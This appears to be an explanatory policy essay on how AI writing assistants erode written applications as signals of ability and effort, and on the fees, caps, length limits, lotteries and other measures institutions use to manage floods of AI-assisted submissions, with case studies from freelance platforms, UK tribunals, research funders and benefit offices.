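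In July 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, according to AcademyHealth (2026). An earlier version would have made Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using AI and similar technology. The bill had not become law by August, and it would not cover marketplace or employer plans.

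## What is lost when a written application no longer shows effort or ability?

An insurer can still check a well-written appeal against the patient's records and the policy's terms. An employer with 60 applications for one small job often has little to check them against, so it has to guess how well each person would do the work. A carefully written application used to be one of the better clues.

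### How a signal differs from an ordeal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might reward something that is of no use to them in itself. If an action is easier for able people than for others, only able people will find it worthwhile, so employers can infer ability from who does it. Spence's example was education, but a cover letter can work the same way.

Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of winning a $300 job by 10 percentage points, which makes the letter worth $30. A programmer who understands the task would pay $10 to avoid the effort of writing one, while a programmer who doesn't would pay $50, because he would have to study the job first. Only the first programmer gains by writing the letter, so the employer can treat it as a sign of ability.

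The forms in the earlier worked example were an ordeal that burdened everyone equally and kept out people who had little to gain. Here both programmers want the job equally, and the letter separates them because one finds it harder to write. The letter is therefore a signal of how able or committed they are, whereas the forms showed how much people wanted something. A letter can also partly show how much someone wants a job, since a person who takes trouble over one application probably wants that job in particular.

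If an assistant reduces the effort of writing a tailored letter to the equivalent of $1 for both programmers, both send one and the employer learns nothing from it. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a theoretical study, reaches the same conclusion. A proportional cut would do less damage. If the effort fell by 90 percent for each, to $1 and $5, the employer could separate them again by asking for something ten times as laborious, though applicants would then work as hard as before.

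### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether written applications worked as signals. They used data from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

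To measure tailoring, they had an AI model answer nine questions about each proposal they scored. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the description and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, and a proposal that was almost identical to another by the same worker got no points on those questions. In a test on a small sample, the model agreed with a human reader at least as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

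The website also recorded how long workers took between opening a job description and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was only about a minute and a half, but when workers spent longer, they wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

Galdin and Silbert express the value of a good proposal as the price cut that would improve a worker's chances equally. The table gives this figure for a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another, and for a reputation score one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely a group varies.)

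| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average score for the proposal, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a more tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

The scores and the two values in the last column come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when workers had had time to adopt AI, but the decline began earlier. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 percent. This advantage started to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10 percent after Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The timing makes AI the most likely cause, although the mix of workers on the website was also changing.

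Employers had good reason to lose interest in better proposals, which no longer predicted that a worker would finish the job with five stars. This later result rests on only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted success, but employers cannot see how long that was. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower.

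The proposals' scores varied more than before, probably because some workers relied on AI and others did not. Employers could still distinguish a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they had less reason to think that a better worker had written the tailored one.

### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert observed everything described so far, but their most widely quoted results come from a model. They used data from before ChatGPT to estimate how able each worker was, the lowest pay each would accept for a job, and how much employers would pay for ability. They then simulated the same market with proposals that take no effort to write and reveal nothing, so employers could judge workers only by price and by visible facts such as reputation and country.

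In this simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tend to need higher pay, and without a way to show their ability they lose to cheaper rivals. Hiring falls most, by 24 percent, for workers who are both very able and expensive. Average pay falls by 5 percent.

Employers lose little, because lower wages make up for the lower quality of the workers they hire. Workers as a group are about 4 percent worse off, even after counting the effort they save on writing. The combined loss is only about 1 percent, so the main effect is to move work from more able people to less able ones.

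The simulation is an extreme case because it assumes that tailoring loses all its value, while in the real market that value fell by 42 percent. The model also leaves out the doubling of applications and gives employers no new way to test applicants. Real winning bids did fall by almost 5 percent, as the model predicts, but this is weak support for it because bids in general also fell, and AI may have made coding jobs cheaper to do.

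### Better letters for some, weaker letters for all

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the website's own writing tool, which produced a tailored letter in one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch, and measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between letter and job description. GPT-4, a much improved model behind ChatGPT, had come out a month before the launch, and they allowed for the possibility that it had affected the two groups differently.

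Using the tool made workers' letters far more tailored, by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seems to have raised their chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7 percent, though this estimate is imprecise. The advantage of having access to the tool faded after two months, even though the letters remained just as tailored. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have learned to recognise AI letters. The effect on job offers was too uncertain to establish.

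Meanwhile, letters in general became less useful to employers. Across 5.5 million applications, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51 percent after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79 percent. The link between callbacks and workers' review scores grew by 5 percent. Employers did not hire more or fewer people overall. Since each job usually goes to one person, some of the callbacks that users gained would probably otherwise have gone to other applicants.

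The tool helped weak writers more than strong ones, which is one reason letters became less informative. Cui and colleagues also found that most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing, and the difference was about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Editing may have improved those letters, but workers may also have edited more carefully when a job suited them.

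Outside this website, a better letter may not help the applicant. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) found in two field experiments that AI improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. AI mostly improved standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good letters written by people more highly.

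### When AI makes able people easier to recognise

The model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make applicants harder or easier to tell apart, depending on who gains most from using it. If AI helps novices a little more than experts, their applications become more alike. If it helps experts much more, the gap widens and employers make fewer mistakes.

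An informal test by the science communicator Cleo Abram illustrates the second case. Abram, who has no art training, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the pictures. Both did better with the generator, but the artist improved much more because he knew which techniques and periods of art history to ask for.

Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea with 343 people in 2023. Some had worked in either data science or management consulting and wrote job applications for both fields. Others had been entrepreneurs in either retail or education and wrote investor pitches for both. Everyone therefore wrote as an expert in one field and a novice in the other. They first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to revise. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert,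 and they knew when a writer had been able to use ChatGPT.

ChatGPT made the texts look better and more alike. Evaluators allowed for this, and on average gave writers a 45 percent chance of being experts with or without ChatGPT. But they found it harder to tell which writers were experts, and the researchers report a 4 to 9 percent increase in screening errors. Evaluators also said they would pay about $2 more, on top of $37, for a background check or market research.

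The evidence that errors increased is weaker than the figures of 4 to 9 percent make it seem. Those figures come from measures of the evaluators' uncertainty and from a logarithmic measure of their errors. Their average squared error rose by only about 1 percent, which could be chance. The evaluators judged poorly even without ChatGPT, so there was little information in the texts to lose. Their average squared error was then about 0.30, and giving every writer a 50 percent chance would have reduced it to 0.25.

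The results were the opposite for writers from countries where English is not the main language. Experts among them gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, perhaps because they knew the English terms in their field and could give it better instructions. When ChatGPT was available, evaluators made fewer errors about these writers by one measure but showed no clear improvement by another. This is some evidence that AI can make writing a better signal of expertise, though it comes from a low-stakes exercise with an early version of ChatGPT.

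### Why employers fall back on the record

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask what an employer should do when some applicants can polish and exaggerate their applications more easily than others. In their model, the employer can see each person's record, such as credentials and work history, but has to infer other abilities from what the person writes.

Polishing makes ability harder to judge when it helps some applicants more than others. As a simplified example, suppose hidden ability ranges from 0 to 10 points, and an application's score is the applicant's ability plus whatever polishing adds. If polishing adds 30 points for everyone, the employer can subtract 30 to recover each applicant's ability. But if the amount varies from 0 to 100 points between applicants, a score of 60 could come from someone of any ability.

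Qian and Yu prove that as polishing skill varies more and more, the best hiring rule approaches one that uses the record alone. The proof covers every possible rule, including complicated ones that give some applicants only a chance of being hired. A general improvement in polishing, however large, does not have this effect by itself.

The very highest scores still provide some information about ability. In the example, an application that scores 108 must come from someone with an ability of at least 8, because polishing adds no more than 100. Qian and Yu therefore propose two tracks. The employer hires people with strong records without asking them to write anything. Some applicants whose records fall short can qualify by meeting a written requirement so demanding that people of low ability would not find it worth the effort.

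The second track lets in few people. If ability and polishing skill are spread evenly in the example, only about one applicant in 500 scores above 108. In one of Qian and Yu's illustrations, the track adds less than 1 percent to the value of the employer's hires, and the gain shrinks as polishing skill varies more. The track helps a few good applicants, but it does not make letters as useful as they used to be.

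The proof assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to ability. This is reasonable for surgeons, whose skill with a chatbot has little to do with their skill at surgery. It is less convincing for jobs that involve writing or using AI, where the most able applicants may also be the best at polishing. Cowgill and colleagues expect AI to help employers under those conditions.

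Employers may keep asking for letters that are no longer useful, because applicants do the work of writing them. Qian and Yu construct a case in which an employer hires exactly the people it would have chosen from their records alone, yet makes them write applications that take almost as much effort as the job is worth to them.

### Who loses when the record replaces writing?

Newcomers lose most, because they have no record to show. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for an otherwise similar worker with no previous jobs there. A proposal one standard deviation better than average closed about 30 percent of that gap. After ChatGPT, the value of such a proposal fell to $14.85, which would close only 17 percent of the earlier gap. The gap has probably grown since then, because employers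 now give more weight to reputation.

A worker's record is also a poor replacement for what the proposals revealed. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the facts employers could see about a worker explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. They mean the kind of ability that a proposal can show, so a good record may still be evidence of other strengths, such as reliability.

Ashlagi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about jobs in general in a 2026 model, which Qian and Yu summarise. As written applications become less informative, a firm relies more on experience and turns away inexperienced people who would have done well. A fairly cheap test between the application and the full interview can give some of them another chance. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring somebody for the first 10 percent of a job before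 offering the rest, which would also let a newcomer start building a record.

Some records may also become less reliable. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models researchers who can either work towards a deep understanding or produce papers quickly with AI. In the model, middling researchers who produce papers quickly with AI can match the publication lists of strong ones. A recruiter who adds a test will catch some of them, but others will pass by luck.

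The old signal was also unfair to some people. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar got more workers hired without making employers less satisfied. Some of those workers had presumably been losing jobs because of their English rather than their ability. For them, an AI assistant removes an unfair barrier. As the letter counts for less and the applicant's record counts for more, an experienced programmer who writes poor English gains and a talented beginner who writes well loses.

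### Grant proposals and short stories

A research proposal signals the applicant's ability, but it also describes a plan that is part of what the funder pays for. Reviewers' judgement of the idea can therefore still have some value when AI has made the proposal look better. The volume of proposals is a more immediate problem. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which pays for researchers to work abroad after their doctorate, received 17,058 applications for its postdoctoral fellowships in 2025, about 65 percent more than in 2024.

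AI probably made those applications easier to write, but tight research budgets elsewhere also gave people more reason to apply, and the total does not show how much each contributed. Whatever the cause, a programme with a fixed budget cannot award more fellowships when more people apply. It has to choose from a larger pool, and its reviewers, who are mostly researchers themselves, have to spend more time reading.

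The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which pays by the word and accepts stories from anyone, had trouble with the volume of submissions even though its editors could still judge their quality. In February 2023 its editor, Neil Clarke, banned more than 500 people for sending machine-written stories, up from about 100 in January and a handful in a normal month before ChatGPT. Many seemed to come from outside the science fiction world, after seeing online advice about making money with AI.

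Clarke said the stories were bad and fairly easy to recognise, so the magazine was unlikely to buy one by mistake. But somebody still had to open each of them, and on 20 February he closed the magazine to submissions until the following month. An editor could avoid most of the problem by accepting work only from previously published writers, but Clarke worried that magazines would respond in ways that shut out new and foreign authors.

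## Can institutions put the friction back fairly?

*Clarkesworld* could close to submissions for a few weeks, but a court or a benefits office has to stay open. To reduce applications, it has to make applying more burdensome in a way that AI assistants can't undo. Governments responded in 56 percent of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with narrow or non-binding measures such as guidance on using AI. In 14 cases (17 percent), they added friction. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from sending comments to a public consultation.

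Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well these responses worked. The best evidence about who stays away when an institution adds friction comes from a British experiment with fees that began long before AI assistants existed.

### What happened when employment tribunals charged fees

Better AI does little to weaken an application fee as a filter, because somebody still has to pay the fee even if an assistant writes the claim. Any office with a payment system can introduce a fee quickly if the law allows it, but many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

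Until July 2013, British workers could take an employer to a tribunal for free. The government then began to charge £390 for simple claims, such as those for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for more complicated claims, such as those for unfair dismissal. It mainly wanted users to pay part of the tribunals' costs, but it also hoped to discourage weak claims. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), officials assumed that every £100 in fees would reduce claims by between 1 and 5 percent. Even the higher figure implied a fall of only about a fifth for claims that cost £390. The number of claims actually fell by 66 to 70 percent and stayed down. The government estimated in its review that the improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8 percent.

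The fees were intended to deter weak claims, but there is no sign that they deterred these more than strong ones. The share of claims that succeeded was consistently lower after the fees than before, and the government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. Success rates are an imperfect measure of strength, however, because they also depend on which cases employers settle.

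Low-value claims fell the most. Before the fees, 34 percent of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000. By 2015/16 only 8 percent did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760.

The break-even chance helps explain this. Tribunals usually ordered a losing employer to refund the fee, but many employers didn't pay. A government study found that even after enforcement action, only 49 percent of winning claimants received their whole award and 35 percent received nothing. Suppose half the winners receive both the award and the refund, and the other half receive nothing. A worker who is owed £400 and has an 80 percent chance of winning would receive £316 on average for a £390 fee, so she doesn't file. A worker with a 10 percent chance of winning £30,000 would receive £1,560 on average for a £1,200 fee, so he files.

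A flat fee therefore deters strong claims for small amounts before it deters weak claims for large ones. England's county courts reduce this problem by linking the fee to the amount claimed. At the time of the judgment, they charged £50 for an online claim of up to £300 and £745 for one between £5,000 and £10,000.

### Why waivers didn't rescue the fees

The government had expected 77 percent of claimants to get a full or partial waiver, but the share was very low at first and had reached only about 29 percent by 2016. A claimant with £3,000 in savings got no help with either fee, even if the money was redundancy pay from the job in dispute. A partner's savings usually counted too. Officials could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year with 86,130 claims. The government's review estimated that about 8,000 of 83,000 people who reported a dispute to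 the conciliation service in 2014/15 gave up on a tribunal claim because they could not afford the fee.

In July 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously struck the fees down. Out-Law reports that Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, accepted that court fees can be justified in principle. But they must be "set at a level that everyone can afford", taking waivers into account, according to New Law Journal's *Tribunal fees get the push* (2017). The court considered a couple on the minimum wage with two children. Even on the government's figures, they would have had to give up new clothes and all other spending beyond bare necessities for about a month to bring a claim.

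Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) summarises another part of the ruling, that a fee can block a claim even when the worker can afford it, if the claim is worth so little that paying the fee makes no sense. A waiver for people on low incomes does not address this, because the fee is too high for the size of the claim, whatever the worker's savings.

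After waivers, the fees also covered only 13 percent of the tribunals' costs, though the government had planned on about a third. Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals* reports that UNISON, the trade union that brought the case, expected the government to refund more than £27 million.

AI assistants could help more people get fee waivers by filling in the form, but a fee cannot filter anyone who is exempt from it. An office must either charge people who can't easily pay or accept that the fee filters only those who can.

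### Australia's proposed fee for information requests

In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to bring back application fees for freedom of information requests, ban anonymous requests, and let officials refuse "vexatious" ones. According to the Parliament of Australia's digest of the bill, most Australian states and territories already charge an application fee of $30 to $58. The federal government received 34,706 requests in 2023–24 and spent $86.2 million on them, or about $2,500 each. A $58 fee would recover just over 2 percent of that average cost, so it would mainly discourage requests.

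The evidence that AI had caused a problem was thin. A minister said the government was being inundated with anonymous requests, many suspected to come from AI bots. The attorney-general later clarified that the online safety regulator had received nearly 600 requests in a short period from an automated generator. The Free Speech Union, which had built the generator, described it as a web form that helped people request documents about themselves. *No bots about it* (Johnson, 2025) reports that officials admitted to a Senate committee that they could not tell whether a request came from AI.

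The proposed fee might not have applied to those 600 requests. People used the generator to ask for documents about their own names or social media accounts, and the bill exempted requests for personal information, which made up 72 percent of the total. That was sensible, since people have a strong claim to see what the state holds about them, but a fair exemption can also cover the requests that prompted the fee.

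The government withdrew the bill on 5 March 2026 because it lacked support in the Senate. Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, said the government was still committed to reform, according to the Senate record on OpenAustralia (2026). InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reports that the opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups had all objected.

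### Would a refundable deposit be fairer?

An office could charge a deposit and return it to everyone whose claim succeeds. In the earlier example of a £1,000 award and an assistant that cuts the effort of filing to £2, a £50 fee raised the break-even chance to 5.2 percent. A £50 deposit sets it at about 5.0 percent. The man with a 3 percent chance still stays away, because he would almost certainly lose his deposit. But for the woman with a 60 percent chance, the average charge falls from £50 to £20.

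A deposit therefore deters nearly the same people as a fee while costing those with good claims much less. It still shuts out anyone who can't pay £50 upfront, and the office itself has to pay the refund, because the tribunal claimants who relied on their employers for refunds often didn't get them.

Keeping the deposit when a claim fails also punishes people who had a reasonable case. The Supreme Court noted that the right of access to justice covers arguable claims that ultimately fail. An office could keep the deposit only when a claim is hopeless, but someone would have to decide which claims are hopeless, and applicants could dispute those decisions too.

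### Caps per person

Institutions can cap how many times each person applies. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher. The NIH (2025) had found evidence that AI tools had let researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Only a small share of researchers had been averaging more than six a year, so the cap won't affect most of them. It may affect those with several genuine projects, because revised and resubmitted applications also count.

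Caps work well against a few people who apply very often, but not against a general rise in applications. Suppose 1,000 researchers submit one application each and another ten submit 40 each, for a total of 1,400. A cap of six per person cuts the total to 1,060. If AI then leads each of the 1,000 to submit a second application, the total rises to 2,060, because the cap doesn't block any of the second applications.

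*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that a cap also requires the institution to verify who applicants are, because otherwise they can evade it by opening more accounts. The NIH can do this easily because researchers apply for grants under their own names and through a university. A public consultation that accepts comments from any email address has no such check.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting the most exposed services to a digital identity system. The office could then enforce a limit automatically and fill in what it already knows about the applicant, which would save honest people some work. More than 100 jurisdictions have some kind of digital identity system, but many of these systems are immature. People without the right documents could lose access, and an official's critic may have good reason to request information anonymously.

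An identity check shows who is applying, but not whether they wrote the application. Websites used to keep automated visitors out with CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to show that a user is human, but software can now solve them. An identity check may not slow an assistant down either if users let it work in a browser where they have already signed in.

### The driving test bots

British driving tests show how hard it can be to enforce a limit of this kind. People used bots to book scarce test slots and then resold them. Learners paid up to £500 for a slot, according to The Independent's *What learner drivers need to know about changes to driving test booking* (2026), although the official weekday fee is £62.

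The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) changed its rules in response. Since 12 May 2026, only learners may book their own test (DVSA, *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services*, 2026). They can now change a booking twice instead of six times, and since June they have only been able to move it to one of the three nearest test centres. These rules make it harder for resellers to book a slot anywhere in the country and transfer it to a buyer.

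The agency looks for unusual activity rather than relying on stronger identity checks, which it was not adding at that stage, according to DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026). DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* reports that it had suspended 1,178 driving licence numbers from online booking, along with seven business accounts. Learners who lose online access can still book by phone, so a false alarm inconveniences them but does not stop them from booking a test.

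Average waits were more than 22 weeks when the rules took effect. By October they had fallen below 20 weeks, according to Jervis in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*. But examiners also gave about 2.16 million tests over the previous year, compared with 1.84 million in the year to March 2025. The extra tests may account for most or all of the improvement. The rules could still have made the queue fairer without making it shorter, by leaving fewer slots for resellers.

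Honest instructors can no longer manage bookings for their pupils either, and DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service* acknowledges that some felt strongly that they needed to. The agency also bans all automated searching, which seems to rule out a learner's own AI assistant as well as a reseller's bot. Learners who want an earlier date have to keep checking the website themselves, which favours those with time to spare. Offering each cancelled slot to the next person on a waiting list would remove the advantage of having a bot or more free time.

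### Limits on length

Caps also don't limit the length of each application. Naito describes reviewers' workload as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If a cap holds the number steady but AI makes each submission take 20 percent longer to review every year, the workload still doubles in about four years. In Naito's simulations, a cap alone is enough only if the work per submission stops growing. The simulations rest on assumed growth rates, so they show how the two effects interact but not how quickly a real office's workload would become unmanageable.

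The obvious remedy is a limit on pages or words. Many appeal courts already limit the length of legal briefs, and a limit would have stopped the 4,000-page letters to the German social court. Most honest applicants could comply easily, particularly as an assistant can shorten a text in seconds. People with complicated cases need a way to ask for more space.

Patent offices charge for length instead. The European Patent Office adds a fee for each page after the 35th and each claim after the 15th (a claim defines part of what the patent protects). After it raised claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for pages, descriptions have grown longer for two decades.

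AI makes such adjustments easier. An assistant can compress 60 pages into 15 while keeping most of the content, but a reviewer may need almost as long to read the denser version. Naito proposes scoring submissions on several countable features, such as pages, claims and references, chosen so that cutting one tends to increase another. Nobody has tested how well such a score predicts reviewers' workload, and Naito expects applicants to learn to get around it, possibly within a year or two.

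### Lotteries above a quality threshold

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, uses a partial lottery. Proposals have to score above a cut-off, and the academy then chooses among them partly at random. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* gives this as an example of rationing that doesn't demand more work from applicants or reviewers. (mySociety is a British charity that builds tools for dealing with government.)

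Suppose a funder has 100 grants and 400 proposals above the cut-off. If it ranks them, reviewers have to separate proposals of almost equal quality, and applicants have reason to polish theirs for a few more points. If it draws lots, each proposal has a 25 percent chance, and applicants gain nothing by polishing beyond the cut-off. Above the cut-off, applicants with premium assistants also have the same chance as those with free ones.

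A lottery can choose among many good applications but doesn't reduce their number. If AI lifts another 400 mediocre proposals over the cut-off, everyone's chance falls to 12.5 percent, and half of the grants go to mediocre proposals. Reviewers still have to score every proposal. If each application is entered separately, people can also improve their odds by submitting more. Someone with six proposals above the cut-off, each with a 25 percent chance, has an 82 percent chance of at least one grant. A lottery therefore works best with a cap on applications per person.

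Lotteries are suitable for allocating grants or scarce places, which nobody is entitled to. An office cannot use a lottery to decide who receives a benefit that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies. It could use one to decide whose claim it handles first, but then some people in urgent need would wait behind others whose need is less urgent.

### Open rules about who goes first

An office can instead put the most important cases first. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which handles complaints about refused information requests, prioritises them by public benefit. A complaint about a hospital's safety record could then come before one about a private quarrel with a council. mySociety argues that an overloaded office should choose its criteria openly and in line with the purpose of the service. Otherwise, by default, it favours whoever has the most resources.

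Priority rules don't change the number of complaints, but they limit the harm a surge does to the most important ones. Low-priority cases may wait a very long time, so an office needs to tell people what to expect.

These rules weaken if they depend on what applicants write, because an assistant can produce a paragraph on the public benefit of almost any request. This may partly explain the surge in urgent applications to the German social courts, since judges have to deal with those first. Criteria the office can check, such as an eviction date or the number of people affected, are harder to exploit.

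### Showing up and waiting

An AI assistant can't attend an appointment, so requiring one restores some hassle that software won't remove soon. It also lets staff ask questions that a polished form leaves open. But the requirement may not deter the right people. Having to apply in person improved targeting in Indonesia, while the closing of disability offices in the United States made targeting worse. Appointments are hardest for disabled people, carers and people who live far from an office. An office can offer home visits or phone interviews, but both use the staff time it was trying to save.

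In August 2026 Naito set out the most elaborate proposal for restoring the effort of applying, intended for patent offices, academic journals and similar institutions. Ordinary submissions would go straight to review. Anyone who exceeded a personal allowance, or sent something unusually long or complex, would have to wait in person at an office that checked their identity at the start and end of the wait. They would then receive a code valid for that one submission.

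For example, the wait would be two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's complexity score to the threshold. A submission that scored eight times the threshold would require 16 hours, which the applicant could split into several visits. Somebody who used AI to produce 100,000 oversized submissions would have to wait at least 200,000 hours. Naito chose time over money because everyone has the same number of hours in a day, while a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other applicants.

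Rich applicants could still hire people to wait for them. Naito accepts this and points out that each submission would still take somebody's time. But for a company, a two-hour wait by a worker paid 30 an hour amounts to a fee of 60, which would stop low-value bulk submissions but not valuable ones. For a submission worth 10,000 with twice the threshold score, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter a company that pays people to wait at that rate.

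Naito also objects that waiting would place a disproportionate burden on people with disabilities and people in remote areas or poor countries. Many legal systems guarantee that an office will accept applications promptly, so the scheme might need new laws or treaties. Applicants could also move to countries without it. Naito presents waiting only as proof that such a mechanism is possible and writes, "We do not recommend it as it stands." Naito would prefer journals and private platforms to start with limits per person and a publicly stated limit on reviewers' hours. In 2026, arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a limit of two submissions a month.

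### Bans on AI text and penalties for false statements

Banning AI-written applications would seem to directly restore the effort that applying used to take. The NIH does not treat an application substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. If it detects AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the researcher for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. Universities pass the rule on to their researchers. At the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section.

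Such a ban depends on accurate detection. Naito cites research in which widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers, while simple instructions to the AI helped its text escape detection. Even a much better detector would flag many innocent people. Suppose that AI wrote 2,000 of 10,000 applications, and a detector flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 1,600 AI-written applications and 400 others, so one in five of the flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong.

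Applicants who obey a ban on AI assistants lose all of the help, while those who ignore it may never get caught. Some of the honest applicants are ill, write poorly or have little English, and an assistant would have helped them most. A ban makes more sense for a research grant, where the funder is paying for the applicant's own ideas, than for a benefit claim, where it doesn't matter who wrote the text if the facts are true.

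Penalties for false statements target harmful acts, such as forging medical certificates, and truthful applicants pay nothing. But they depend on the office finding the lies. If it thoroughly checks one claim in ten, and an unchecked forgery always wins £1,000, the fine has to exceed £9,000 for forgers to lose money on average. If it checks half, a fine of just over £1,000 is enough.

The assistant's mistakes also complicate penalties, because a user may unknowingly submit an invented ruling or a wrong date. If the office fines every error, cautious people with good claims may not apply. If it fines only deliberate lies, it has to prove intent, and users can blame the software. Asking applicants to confirm a few key facts themselves, each in its own box, would make it clearer what they are responsible for. Neither penalties nor confirmations deter truthful applications that have little chance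 of success.

### How the options compare

Nobody has tested these options side by side, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on the cases.

| Option | Speed | Fairness | Cost to the honest applicant | Durability against better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee with waivers | Fast, if legal | Poor: excludes small claims and people just above the waiver limit | The whole fee | High |
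| Refundable deposit | Fairly fast | Better, but excludes people without cash | Little if the claim succeeds | High |
| Cap per person | Fast if identities are already reliable | Good, except for people with many real needs | Usually none | High against volume, none against length |
| Length limit | Fast | Good, with exceptions for complicated cases | Low | Moderate: AI can write more densely |
| Lottery above a threshold | Moderate | Good for grants, unsuitable for legal rights | Risk of losing by chance | Moderate: AI can lift weak proposals over the threshold |
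| Open priority rule | Moderate | Good if the criteria fit the purpose | A longer wait for low-priority cases | High only if the office can check the facts |
| In-person step | Moderate: needs staff and offices | Poor without home visits or other alternatives | Travel and time | High |
| Waiting tied to identity | Slow: may need new laws | Poor: the rich can hire waiters | Hours for each complex submission | High against bulk, low against valuable submissions |
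| Ban on AI text | Fast to announce | Poor: false accusations, and loss of help | All the effort AI would have saved | Low |
| Penalty for false statements | Moderate: needs checks | Good if limited to deliberate lies | Little, apart from fear of mistakes | Depends on how well the office detects forgeries |

The durable options all require something an assistant can't supply in bulk, such as money, a verified identity or physical presence. People in need are often short of money and may struggle to travel, but most can prove who they are. The least harmful starting point for grants, journals and consultations is therefore to limit the number of submissions per verified person and the length of each one.

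Courts and benefits offices have less freedom. Naito notes that a cap would be much harder to justify for litigants, who have a right to go to court. Some courts instead require people who have repeatedly filed hopeless lawsuits to get a judge's permission before filing another, which takes up judges' time but doesn't affect other litigants. Schmitz and colleagues worry that an office will charge a fee or close its online channel during a surge because nothing else is ready in time. They recommend that governments work out now which services are most exposed and which measures would be legal.

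## Can institutions manage without the filter?

A government that already knows a family's income and where its children go to school doesn't need the parents to report either. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, pays a yearly school allowance to lower-income families. Parents once had to apply, and many didn't, often because they didn't know how or didn't realise their child qualified, according to VRT NWS's *40,000 children benefit from automatic school grant payments*. In 2019 the region began using software to check who was entitled to the allowance and paying it without an application.

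According to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 Flemish primary and pre-school pupils receive school allowance*, the share of pupils who received the allowance rose within a year from 22 to 38 percent in pre-schools and from 27 to 39 percent in primary schools. The same reform merged the allowance into a wider package of child benefits, so changes to the rules may explain part of the increase.

### How automatic payment works

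The Flemish system uses data matching, linking separate databases to find the people who qualify. The organisation that pays a family's child benefit looks up the child's school enrolment and the parents' tax records, according to Vlaanderen.be's *Schooltoeslag (school allowance)*. It then pays the allowance the same way as the child benefit, so it doesn't need to ask for bank details. If something is missing, it writes to the parents.

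Automatic payment spares people the application form, but some still have to wait for the money. In one recent year, about 350,000 children, or 70 percent of those expected to qualify, received a school subsidy a week before term, according to The Brussels Times' *350,000 children get school subsidy before 1 September*. The others had to wait until the autumn because the authorities had not finished processing their data.

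Portugal reports a much larger effect from automating its energy bill discount in 2016. EIPA's *ASET* puts the increase in recipient families at roughly 400 percent. But *Automatic assignment of the social electricity rate* (2016) reports that the government also planned to raise the income limits, so automation can't explain the whole increase.

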